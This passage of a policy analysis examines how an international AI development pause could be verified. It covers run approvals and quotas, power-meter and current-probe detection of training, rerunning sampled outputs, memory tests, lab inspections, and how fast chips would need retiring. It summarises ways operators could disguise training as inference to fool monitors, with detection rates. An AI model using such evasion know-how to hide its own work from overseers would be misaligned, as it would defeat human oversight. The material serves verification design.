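For a run in the middle range, the government would first send the coordinating body the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Both countries' inspectors would have to approve the run in writing, and either side could demand changes. During the run, the coordinating body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a halt if its abilities looked worrying. Inspectors could not take any data away.

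The list of techniques may matter more than the FLOP limit, because it would keep new and more efficient methods out of approved runs. The double veto is harder to defend, because it would let China hold up an American cancer project, or the US hold up a Chinese one, and the draft sets no deadline for a decision. The two rivals might approve each other's projects quickly for fear of retaliation, or they might approve almost nothing.

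The coordinating body could also make exceptions for activities such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. Some scientific models would need one, such as ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale trained in 2024 with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP. But an exception based on purpose is easy to abuse, since a large "medical" model trained on general text would also learn to write and program. Inspectors would do better to check the training data, because a model trained only on protein sequences is unlikely to become general-purpose.

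### Safety research

An exception for AI safety research is much harder to make, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and doubts that a regulator could separate them. It proposes quotas instead. An AI company might have to use at least 70% of its computing to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving up to 5% for improving its models.

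The company would have to publish the code and results of its safety research, apart from approved exceptions such as details of a model's architecture. If it used its safety quota to make its models more capable, it would pay for all the computing and its competitors would get the benefit. The quota would start at about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies used all of it on capabilities, and rise to 25% if the arrangement worked.

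These quotas are meant to slow down American companies while they continue to train new models. For a pause, the AI Futures Project would raise the share for outside customers to 100% and require any chip not serving them to stand idle. This rule is simple to state and leaves no room for frontier training, but it also ends safety research on the chips it covers.

In a race, publishing research takes away one company's advantage, but during a pause it gives any more efficient training method to everyone, including the owners of hidden chips. Plan A would nevertheless make all AI research public, partly because that makes cheating easier to notice. The MIRI draft would ban the publication of prohibited research. MIRI's approach seems safer as long as a census leaves many chips unaccounted for. Under it, inspectors could still see everything, but independent scientists could not check some of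 the results.

In Mint, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday instead suggest phasing out most training-capable chips but allowing some to remain in "internationally governed scientific preserves" for declared and transparent research. The idea takes up only one sentence of the article, with no size limit or procedure for choosing projects.

Such sites would still be easier to audit than quotas, because any AI experiment found elsewhere would be a violation. Under quotas, every company would have some research chips among its other chips, and auditors would have to track the share used for research. Joint management would also stop one country from gaining a private lead. But the host government could seize the site, so the number of chips there has to be small enough to give other countries time to respond.

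### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is small-scale post-training. The MIRI draft would require approval for it only above 10²² FLOP. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, that is enough to train on about 17 billion tokens, more than twice the length of the English Wikipedia, so a company could keep its chatbot up to date with the news without seeking approval.

It could also do ten such runs one after another and reach a total of 10²³ FLOP without reporting any of them. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the total further training of a model and its descendants. The size of a run is also a poor guide to its danger, because a very small run can remove a model's refusal to help with weapons. A fine-tuned model should therefore pass a safety test before it goes on the approved list.

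### Inference inside AI laboratories

When a developer uses its own model internally, the chips do the same calculations as when they serve the public, but the developer can use the results directly to build its next model. The 100% rule would end this use. The MIRI draft would allow it but would ban research, whether by people or machines, into better ways to train general-purpose models, training methods that work outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips.

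Scher and colleagues warned that it is far easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They thought the models of August 2025 were probably not capable enough to speed up AI research much, but that judgement may not hold for long. A year later, the AI Futures Project's staff gave median forecasts ranging from 2027 to 2030 for AI that fully automates programming.

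Several proposals would restrict AI-run research without banning it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors audit the jobs that use the most computing, limit how long AI agents may work alone, and monitor how much computing a laboratory uses for its own inference. The proposal would also bar AI systems from starting training runs or approving the release of new models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes restrictions that would apply only once automated research passed a defined risk threshold. Companies would then have an incentive to move computing to inference and new applications, or to making automated research safer.

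The AI Futures Project has also proposed that AI companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This would work while new models kept appearing, but nine months into a pause the newest model would qualify too. A fixed capability limit would not expire this way. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) goes further and argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiating an international slowdown. For a pause already in force, a ban on AI-run capabilities research seems the right starting point, because the results of that research would be almost impossible to take back.

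### How inference adds to the overhang

Inference can bring a future model closer even if nobody trains anything during the pause, for example by producing training data. A model can write millions of problems and solutions, and a second model can discard the wrong ones. Suppose an H100 running a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 500 tokens per second, which uses about 10% of the chip's rated speed. A thousand such chips would produce 16 trillion tokens in a year, roughly as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Much of this text would be repetitive or wrong, but the best of it would be valuable. The whole dataset would fit on a few hard drives, so it would remain even if the chips were later retired.

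A developer could also collect a model's successful attempts at reinforcement learning tasks during the pause and train on them afterwards. These attempts would be less useful for a much better model, which learns more from its own, but they would still save time. Someone could also use them to get around a FLOP limit. If generating attempts takes 90% of the computing and inspectors count only the computing used to update the weights, a project of 10²⁴ FLOP would be counted as 10²³.

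The most serious contribution may come from automated research. Models can read papers, write training code and test ideas in small experiments. Five thousand H100s could run about 6,300 experiments of 10²² FLOP in a year. None would need approval under the MIRI draft if people rather than inspectors decided what counted as forbidden research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. If one of these experiments led to another discovery of that size, 40,000 H100s could match Grok 4's training run in seven weeks instead of a year.

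These routes stay open even if a company serves only outside customers. The customer might be a data company that sells the results back to the developer, or a foreign laboratory that trains its own model on the answers. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar AI companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data and conversation records. It admits that a company could still stockpile AI-generated data before the rule took effect, and that engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

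### What the restrictions would cost users

Most people who use a chatbot would notice little at first. They might get cheaper or faster service, because chips that had been training new models could serve them instead. Over time, they would miss out on the improvements that new models would have brought. Developers would also have to correct a model's mistakes with specially written training examples instead of ordinary conversations.

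Businesses would lose more. A company that wanted billions of tokens of worked mathematics or computer code would have to explain why, since the order would look the same as one for training data. Limits on how long agents may work alone would interrupt large software projects unrelated to AI research. University researchers in machine learning would have to stop some of their work or apply to do it at a shared site.

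Users would lose privacy if auditors had to read their requests to find out what a model was doing. Deleting the records quickly would protect users and keep the text away from developers, but would also destroy evidence of misuse. One compromise would be to encrypt the records so that the company and the inspectors could only unlock them together. To limit the burden, inspectors could examine only the accounts that use the most computing.

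### Dividing up 100,000 chips

Suppose a declared data center has 100,000 H100s and its government adapts the AI Futures Project's quotas to a pause. Outside customers get 70,000 chips, of which 10,000 are for simulation. Safety research gets 25,000, and the last 5,000 go to narrow training and fine-tuning instead of training better general-purpose models. The table shows what each share could do if its owner misused it for training, assuming 40% utilization and fast links.

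| Use | Chips | Training possible in a year | Time to repeat Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public inference | 60,000 | 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 months |
| Scientific simulation | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 years |
| Safety research | 25,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 19 months |
| Narrow training and fine-tuning | 5,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 years |

In one year, the safety researchers' 25,000 chips could do about 320 training runs at MIRI's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, or nearly two thirds of a run the size of Grok 4's. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the same chips could train a model that matches Grok 4 in about six months after one year of progress, and in about two months after two years. The inference chips are the largest risk at the start, but slow links between them can limit their use for training. Research chips can't be limited this way because many experiments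 need fast links.

A quota that looks safe for one building can be far too large when applied worldwide. At the end of 2025, 5% of the world's AI chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in 15 days. A pause therefore needs an absolute limit on each country's research chips. For a one-year training step, the limit would be about 40,000 H100-equivalents at the start and 13,000 a year later if training methods became three times as efficient.

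Forty thousand chips could still support a lot of science. In a year, they could do 500 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each. They equal about 2,500 clusters of 16 H100s, the size MIRI gives for a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory.

### A rule for deciding

Inspectors could decide most requests by asking what the job would produce. A weather forecast or an answer to a customer does little to bring the next frontier model closer. A modified model might bring it closer, and a stock of training data or a more efficient training method would.

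| Decision | Conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The job runs an approved model or no AI model, the results go to an outside user, and inspectors can confirm this | Chatbots, translation, weather simulation |
| Limit | The job changes or studies a model, uses approved techniques, and stays within a FLOP limit that includes the model's earlier fine-tuning | Medical models, news updates, safety experiments at a research site |
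| Refuse | The job exceeds the limit, produces training data for general-purpose models, seeks cheaper ways to train them, or cannot be verified | Frontier training, bulk generation of worked solutions for an AI developer, AI-run capabilities research |

If a job fits more than one row, the stricter decision applies. Before approving anything in the middle row, inspectors would add up the chips already assigned to such work across the country, since many small permits could together exceed the 40,000-chip limit. If inspectors could not determine what a group of chips was doing, the MIRI draft would require the owner to switch them off.

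## Checking what the monitored chips are doing

To enforce a list of permitted work, inspectors need to find out what each chip is doing. An owner could train a model on servers that are supposedly answering customers' questions, and a visitor would see no difference. Engineers have proposed five kinds of check, each closer to the calculation itself than the last. None has yet been used to enforce an agreement between governments.

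| Check | What it observes | What it can show | Secrets at risk | Readiness for installed chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | People, machines, cables | Declared chips are still in place | Site layout | Ready now |
| Power and network meters | Electricity use, volume of data | Whether the work resembles training | Few with slow meters, more with fast probes | Meters exist, but detection is unproven at scale |
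| Rerunning a sample | Inputs and outputs | The declared model produced the outputs | Model weights, users' requests | Perhaps a year, plus a site both sides trust |
| Memory tests | Answers to random queries | The chip has no room for a hidden model | Almost none | No robust demonstration |
| Security features on the chip | Work inside the chip | What ran, and for how long | Few, if they work as intended | Up to two years of development, then installation |

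### Inspectors, cameras and business records

Monitoring by inspectors and cameras could start immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They would mainly make sure that declared chips stay in the building. They could also detect new cables or unexpected deliveries, but not what a processor was calculating.

Business records would be more informative. Cloud companies already log which chips each customer rents, for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much power they use. Ansari rates these records as usable today. A cloud company could also add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the training limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. Repeating Grok 4's training run would take about 350 million H100-hours, which would be hard to overlook.

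However, a customer could divide the work among several cloud companies, and the records leave out chips that owners run for themselves. The records are also weak evidence when the government being checked controls the company that keeps them.

### Measuring power use

In each training step, chips draw more power while they calculate than while they exchange results, so the power use of a data center with one large training run rises and falls in a steady cycle, often about once a second. Power use during inference is less regular because the mix of requests keeps changing.

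*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that finds this cycle and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. In tests on simulated readings for a whole data center, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A fairly modest meter would be enough if it took at least two readings a second.

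They also simulated eight disguises. The strongest hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the software caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, the disguise also meant that training needed 93–267% more computing to reach the same result. If the same were true of a frontier model, 100,000 H100s would take nine to 18 months, instead of five, to match Grok 4's training run.

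These results come from a computer model, and nobody has yet confirmed them at a real data center. The software also looks for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but Llama 3.1 took about six seconds per training step. Inspectors could search for slower cycles, but they would need longer recordings.

A probe next to the chip gives much more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a drop in current at the end of each step, when the chip updates the weights.

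Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of making training look like inference. The software caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even without earlier examples of the same disguise. It caught the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time after they added a rule to detect the weight update. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

Software that learns from examples of cheating may miss a method nobody has thought of. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) avoids this by training the software only on declared work, so that anything else raises an alarm. The test used one H200, which switched between inference and hidden training of a small model. The software caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, some only five seconds long, and typically did so within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared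 work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time.

This method depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training and still appear to work normally. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be training. They should also record the declared work on several days, because a monitor that used a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. A company that serves many models would have to record them all.

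There could also be too many false alarms to handle. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is very good for a single chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for large groups of chips raising them together, which no published experiment has tried. A big training run should produce such groups.

Owners may object to fast probes because the probes can reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used such physical signals to work out a model's design and even its weights. Owners would find a slow meter for the whole building easier to accept.

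### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

It is harder to tell from power readings how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied this with Nvidia's older A100 chips. Their calculation starts from a simple limit:

hidden operations ≤ unexplained energy ÷ energy per hidden operation

On an A100, a 16-bit operation uses between 1.1 and 2.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the data. An inspector who knows only the number of declared operations has to allow for the higher figure. If the declared work used only 1.1 picojoules per operation, the remaining 1.1 would be enough for two hidden 8-bit operations, which can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each. The hidden work would also have to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

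Kimpson and colleagues combine the two limits and calculate that the hidden work could, in the worst case, reach 116% of the chip's capacity at its declared precision. The figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The worst case assumes several conditions that may never occur together, but the researchers hid 41% in tests.

If inspectors reran the declared work and measured its energy use, the worst case would fall to 34%. It would fall to about 6% if the hidden work also had to resemble part of a real language model and the chip's background power use stayed within a narrower range. Both figures require inspectors to know the chip's clock speed, and no independent way to read it is ready for use. For now, power readings are better evidence of what kind of work a chip is doing than of how much work it is doing.

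### Rerunning a sample of the work

Network meters have a similar limitation. They show how much data leaves a group of chips, which helps to enforce limits on the links, but not whether the data are really answers to customers. Inspectors can check this by rerunning some of the work.

Suppose an owner declares that a rack of servers is running a certain model. A device on the rack's network cable records everything that goes in and comes out. Inspectors later pick some of the requests at random, so the owner cannot predict which ones they will check. A trusted machine runs the declared model on the same requests and compares its answers with the recorded ones. If they match, the rack handled those requests as the owner declared. The chips might also have done other work between requests, but the results did not leave the rack in those answers.

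As with counting chips, checking a small sample is enough. If an undeclared model produced 0.1% of the recorded answers, 3,000 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers. Rerunning one request in a thousand would take about 1,000 trusted chips for every million under inspection.

During a permitted training run, the owner would save copies of the partly trained model at regular intervals. The trusted machines could then start from one copy, repeat the training steps that followed, and check whether the result matches the next copy.

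The main difficulty is that the same model may give slightly different answers to the same question, because chips round their results and the order in which they add numbers can depend on how many requests they are handling. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate some mismatches. In the prototypes so far, about 1% of a server's output could come from an undeclared model without looking suspicious, and checking a larger sample would not remove this margin.

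Whether 1% is small enough depends on the kind of training. If a rack is allowed to send 100 kilobytes per second, the unexplained 1% is 1 kilobyte per second. At that rate, 10 gigabytes of gradients would take nearly four months to leave the rack, which is far too slow for ordinary training. But the same rate could carry about 43 million tokens of text a day, which could be useful for reinforcement learning.

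Both sides also have to trust the machines that do the checking. The inspectors need to know that the owner has not tampered with these machines, and the owner needs to know that they will not leak model weights or customers' requests. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". The most practical arrangement is probably for both sides to guard a small data center in the owner's country that has no outside connections.

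In principle, a cryptographic proof could confirm an answer without revealing the model. Kimpson and colleagues point to research from 2026 in which a "hollow" model passed such a test with little computation, so these proofs cannot yet replace rerunning the computation.

### Accounting for time and memory

Even if every answer matches, the chips may have had time left over for undeclared jobs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how an owner could prove that it had not trained a forbidden model by producing a receipt for every job and showing that the jobs together used the site's entire capacity. Inspectors could check the receipts by rerunning a sample of the jobs and timing each one.

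A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If verified jobs account for 95% of them, the other 3.6 million are unexplained, equivalent to 5,000 chips running all month. Those chips would need eight years to repeat Grok 4's training run. At a site with a million H100s, the same 5% is equivalent to 50,000 chips, which would need less than ten months.

An honest owner could easily fail this test, because chips are often idle when demand is low. Inspectors would need a way to confirm that the chips were idle, and power readings might be enough.

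Inspectors can use memory tests to check directly for a hidden model. They have the chips fill their memory with random-looking numbers generated from a short starting value, then request randomly chosen parts of the sequence from randomly chosen chips. Recalculating the numbers takes time, so only a chip that has stored them can return them quickly. While the numbers fill the memory, there is no room for anything else. Afterwards, the owner reloads the approved model and resumes normal use.

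The test reveals almost nothing about the owner's business, but it has to be extremely thorough. A rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each has 19.2 terabytes in total, and a hidden 1-gigabyte model would occupy only 0.005% of that. Servers also contain other memory that outsiders may find hard to examine.

Frequent tests would also be disruptive. Reloading a 2-terabyte model over one 400-gigabit link takes 40 seconds, so doing it every five minutes would take up 13% of the chips' working time, not counting the test itself. Owners could shorten the delay by adding links, but inspectors would have more connections to watch.

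### Security features on the chip

Chips already collect much of the information that inspectors want. According to Ansari, an H100 has counters for its operations, memory use, power and traffic with other chips. But the manufacturer included them to help engineers find faults. The owner's software reads them, so a dishonest owner could report false values or repeat old ones.

Even genuine readings can be misleading. Gargiulo and Kulp cite a 2026 study by Rahman and Tajdari that used data from the chip to recognise training with 98% accuracy overall, but only 43% accuracy for the disguise that was hardest to detect.

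Nvidia's chips also offer confidential computing, a mode that could restrict a chip to running code both sides have approved while keeping the data secret from both. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a determined government.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using security features to issue a certificate for each job. The owner would declare whether the job was training or inference and where in memory it kept the weights and data. The system would certify a log of the work, which inspectors could later test on trusted machines. The inspectors would also have to check that the owner had not deleted any certificates, for instance by confirming that the certified jobs added up to the site's full capacity.

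AI models could help search the logs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests running a language model on site, so that the owner could be confident it was not sending information elsewhere. An operator who did not mind being noticed could keep adjusting a forbidden job until the model passed it. Trying to keep a violation secret would be riskier, because a better model might search the old logs years later and find it.

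The most ambitious option for installed chips is to put a secure processor beside each one, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. This processor could save copies of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari says no published study has measured how much such a processor would slow the chip down.

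### How good the checks would have to be

Reinforcement learning sets the hardest standard, because most of its computing looks like inference. A developer with some undeclared chips might use its monitored chips to attempt tasks and the undeclared ones to update the model. An informal analysis of this danger, which assumes that 5% of a developer's chips are hidden, concludes that current prototypes would hardly slow training down. Inspectors would have to meet at least one of three requirements:

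- verified work accounts for more than 95% of the monitored chips' computing or memory;
- the chips' memory is wiped every few minutes;
- less than 0.01% of a server's output is unexplained.

According to the analysis, any one of these would delay training by at least a year with today's methods, unless AI systems were already speeding up research. When the analysis was published, no demonstration had met any of them, although its author later judged that engineers could develop some of the checks at short notice.

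No test published by November 2026 appears to have met them either. Checks on output would have to become a hundred times stricter to get from 1% to 0.01%. Power readings come closer in the best case, where about 6% of a chip's capacity could still be hidden, or 3% if a trusted sensor measured the chip's background power use directly. But those figures apply to one type of chip, under conditions inspectors cannot yet create.

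Accounting for even 95% of the computing done on monitored chips might not be enough. The 95% figure is based on the idea that secret work on those chips adds little if the developer already has as much capacity elsewhere. If a good census left only 0.5% of chips uncounted, the unexplained 5% would be ten times as large as the uncounted capacity, and inspectors would need to account for about 99.5%.

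### Inspecting the whole laboratory

Inspectors could avoid many of these technical problems by watching the developers as well as the chips. Under this approach, which AI Frontiers calls whole-laboratory inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question employees and would have read-only access to internal messages, code, work logs and records of computer use.

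This could start soon because, according to AI Frontiers, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments. AI agents could search these records for possible violations. Inspectors could hardly rely on a company's own agents for this, as the article suggests, because the company controls them.

Access to people and plans would help inspectors most in enforcing rules about research. A power meter might show that a chip is running a model, but not that the model is designing its successor. Engineers' messages and code probably would show that. Inspectors could also see which skills a training dataset was meant to improve, which would help them enforce limits on post-training.

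The obvious drawback is the loss of secrecy. AI Frontiers argues that rival governments can already steal most trade secrets through hacking, bribery or departing employees. That is a fair point about individual secrets, but reading everything at once would reveal far more than occasional theft does. During a pause, it would also give each government the other's most efficient training methods.

AI Frontiers compares the plan to the Soviet and American inspections that helped end the nuclear arms race, but those inspectors counted warheads and did not read weapon designers' correspondence. Governments might accept such intrusion at a few leading companies for a year or two while engineers developed less intrusive checks. This approach would be much less practical for the thousands of other organisations that own AI chips, and it could not reveal a secret project at a site the inspectors did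 not know about.

### Switching off chips that nobody can verify

If the available checks do not show what a chip is doing, the safest course is to switch it off. The MIRI draft would require this, which puts the burden of proof on the owner. Owners earn nothing from a chip while it is off, so they would have a reason to cooperate with inspectors.

Verifying that a chip is off is much easier than finding out what it is running. A disconnected chip draws no power, while a busy H100 and its share of the server draw about 1,000 watts. If someone secretly ran 1% of the chips in a hall of 100,000, the hall's power meter would show about a megawatt. Metering power would put no secrets at risk and would work with every type of chip.

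The owner would have to disconnect the chips rather than leave them idle. Kimpson and colleagues measured an idle A100 drawing between 63 and 96 watts. A hall of 100,000 such chips would draw at least 6 megawatts, and variation in that draw could hide secret work. Technicians would cut the power to the hall, and inspectors would seal the switches and put meters and cameras on every power line. Inspectors would also make surprise visits to check that the meter readings were accurate.

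The parties could begin a pause before better checks were ready by running only as many chips as they could verify. Suppose each government is allowed at most 40,000 H100-equivalents of unexplained computing, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in a year. The number of chips it can run is then 40,000 divided by the share of their capacity that inspectors cannot account for.

| Share of capacity unaccounted for | H100-equivalents that could run |
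|---|---|
| 34% (worst case for power readings with rerunning) | 120,000 |
| 5% (the minimum requirement above) | 800,000 |
| 1% | 4 million |
| 0.3% | 13 million |

The United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so inspectors would have to account for about 99.7% of that capacity before all the chips could run. The limit on unaccounted capacity could be looser if the links between chips were slow, but it should be stricter if training methods improved. If methods became three times as efficient in a year, the government would have to switch off two thirds of the running chips unless the checks also improved.

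A switched-off chip can run again soon after someone restores the power. The other governments would therefore need an alarm that reached them within minutes, and they would have to include these chips when calculating breakout time.

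## Working out how fast chips must be retired

Switching chips off or slowing the links between them leaves the stock intact, so its effective compute keeps growing as training methods improve. Retiring chips can permanently offset that growth. How fast they would need to be retired depends on how much algorithmic efficiency improves each year, which nobody can yet predict for a pause.

### The basic rule

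Let g be the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows in a year. At g = 3, a third of the chips can do after one year what all of them could do before, so governments would have to retire the other two thirds to keep effective compute constant. In general:

share to retire each year = 1 − 1/g

The time it takes to shrink the stock to a given size at that rate is:

years = ln(starting stock ÷ final stock) ÷ ln g

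The table applies both formulas to the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025.

| g | Share to retire each year | Retired in the first year | Time to fall to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 1.8 million | 56 years |
| 1.2 | 17% | 3.3 million | 29 years |
| 1.5 | 33% | 6.7 million | 13 years |
| 3 | 67% | 13.3 million | 5 years |
| 6 | 83% | 16.7 million | 3 years |
| 60 | 98% | 19.7 million | 16 months |

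Frequent small cuts would work better than one large cut a year. At g = 3, effective compute would triple before each annual cut, which would then have to remove two thirds of the chips. Retiring just under 9% of the remaining chips every month also removes two thirds in a year, but without that build-up.

The formula assumes that nobody makes new training chips. If the stock still grew 2.6-fold a year, as it did before November 2026, owners would have to retire 87% of it each year at g = 3 to keep effective compute constant.

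Gan models a pause in which nobody makes this correction and computing capacity doubles every six months. With his illustrative numbers, the agreement is worth keeping for both countries only until month 18.9. By then, the time to respond to a secret breakout has fallen to 6.9 months, and deterring one would take more monitoring than either side would pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8. Holding effective compute constant would remove the growth that causes this deadline.

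However, it would not make a breakout any slower than on the first day. At g = 3, the 100,000 chips left after five years could match Grok 4's training run in about 17 hours, the same time that all 20 million would theoretically have needed at the start. The remaining chips may even be more dangerous because, unlike the original 20 million, they could fit in one data center.

Lengthening breakout time requires deeper cuts than keeping it from shrinking. Suppose governments wanted to reduce the stock within five years until all the remaining chips together would need a year to match Grok 4's training run. They would have to retire 81% of the remaining chips every year at g = 1.5, and 90% at g = 3. It seems more realistic to create most of the initial delay with slow links and locks, and to use retirement to stop that delay from shrinking.

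### How fast training methods improve

Barnett cites a range for g of 3 to 60, which combines studies that measured different things. The low end goes back to *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and MIT. They compared more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months. That gives a g of 2.8. Their margin of error ran from five to 14 months, so g could have been between 1.8 and 5.3.

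The study covers only the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word. It leaves out post-training, which has become much more important since 2023.

The high end comes from a 2025 analysis by Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft. He compared frontier models with later models that reached similar benchmark scores using much less training compute. This comparison captures savings from every source, including cleaner data and better post-training. It also counts a saving when a small model learns from a larger model's answers, although someone had to train the larger model first. Developers may also have prepared the later models for those particular benchmarks, which would exaggerate the gain.

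The appropriate value of g depends on the violator's goal. A violator trying to reproduce an existing model can learn from that model's answers, so a high g is plausible. A violator trying to go beyond the frontier would have no better model to learn from, so a g near 3 seems more realistic.

How fast chips must be retired depends heavily on g. At g = 60, governments would have to scrap nearly the whole stock in the first year, and no phase-out could keep up. If that were the true rate during a pause, they would have to rely on restricting research.

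### How much a pause would slow progress

All of these estimates come from years when developers were running more and larger experiments. A pause would end the largest experiments, and g would fall if the gains depend on scale.

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier estimates implied that training had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature added a further gain of less than tenfold. Most of the rest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

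At small scale, the total gain was less than a hundredfold in 11 years, so g was at most about 1.5. If progress during a pause resembled progress on small models, governments could retire a third of the stock each year instead of two thirds.

But a method that works well at large scale can come from a small experiment. Vaswani and colleagues trained the larger of their original transformers in 2017 on eight Nvidia chips in three and a half days. They estimated that the training took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is less than 1/400 of the MIRI draft's lowest reporting threshold, so a ban on large runs would not have prevented the invention.

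It would have made the invention's value much harder to see. Many ideas that help small models stop helping at larger scale, and without large experiments nobody can be sure which ones will still work. A violator would have to risk its one big run on methods it had tested only at small scale, or spend months of its breakout time testing them further.

Having fewer chips for research should also slow progress. If the square-root rule in Gan's model also applies to efficiency, and g is 3 with today's research computing, then cutting that computing to a quarter lowers g to 1.7, cutting it to a tenth lowers g to 1.4, and cutting it to a hundredth lowers g to 1.1. These figures are only illustrative. Retiring chips would thus partly reduce the need to retire more, provided that the retired chips had been used for research rather than for serving customers.

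Capable AI models could offset much of this slowdown. In Gan's scenario, a model that surpasses human scientists makes research ten times as fast as a model that automates machine learning engineering does, given the same computing power. A pause that began late would therefore start with a higher g, even if nobody trained another model.

Restricting research is the other way to lower g. Like the MIRI draft, *Article VIII* of the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website would restrict research into better training methods and AI chips. It also covers approaches to AI other than machine learning.

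To enforce such rules, Barnett suggests keeping track of researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to take part, and interviews would reveal little if AI systems did the research. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since people can't unlearn a better method. A failed restriction would permanently lower the number of chips that governments could safely leave in use.

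For planning, a g of about 1.5 seems reasonable if a pause ends large experiments and restricts research, and 3 is the cautious figure. Both are guesses, which governments could improve by having a trusted team train the same small model every year with the best known methods and record how many FLOP it took. This test would miss secret methods and methods that help only at large scale, so the true g could be higher than measured.

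### How many chips would disappear anyway

Some chips would fail every year even if governments retired none. Meta's paper on Llama 3 gives one of the few detailed public records of such failures, from 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faulty chips interrupted training 148 times, and faults in their memory interrupted it another 72 times. If each fault had destroyed a chip, the loss would have been about 9% a year. Technicians can often clear such faults with a restart or a repair, so the permanent loss was probably much smaller.

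Losing 9% of chips a year would offset a g of only 1.1. At that rate, 7.8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents would still work after ten years. The stock is also young. If it grew 2.6-fold in the past year, about 60% of its capacity is less than a year old, and few of those chips would fail from age early in a pause. Chips that owners had switched off would wear out even more slowly.

Normally, competition removes chips from frontier use long before they break. Mihir Kshirsagar writes in *AI Chip Lifespans*, a Princeton CITP note, that companies write chips off over five or six years, but the chips stay competitive at the frontier for only one or two. The hourly price of renting an H100 fell from a peak of more than $8 to $2.10 in December 2025. By then, Kshirsagar argues, the price covered little more than the cost of running the chip.

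When a data center cannot get more electricity, its owner can earn more by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. If owners scrapped chips after five or six years, they would remove 17% to 20% of a steady stock each year, enough to offset a g of about 1.2.

A halt to chip production would end this cycle. H100 rental prices would probably rise, giving owners good reason to repair their chips. Owners could also salvage parts from broken servers and run the remaining chips at lower power to make them last. Accounting lifetimes are therefore a poor guide to how quickly the stock would shrink during a pause.

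Replacing a chip does not necessarily retire it, because the owner may sell it to a smaller company. Princeton CITP notes that Nvidia justifies the longer accounting lives by pointing to such resales. A resold chip is harder to track but can do as much training as before. Governments would therefore have to collect chips when owners replace them, before they are resold.

### The hardwired pause

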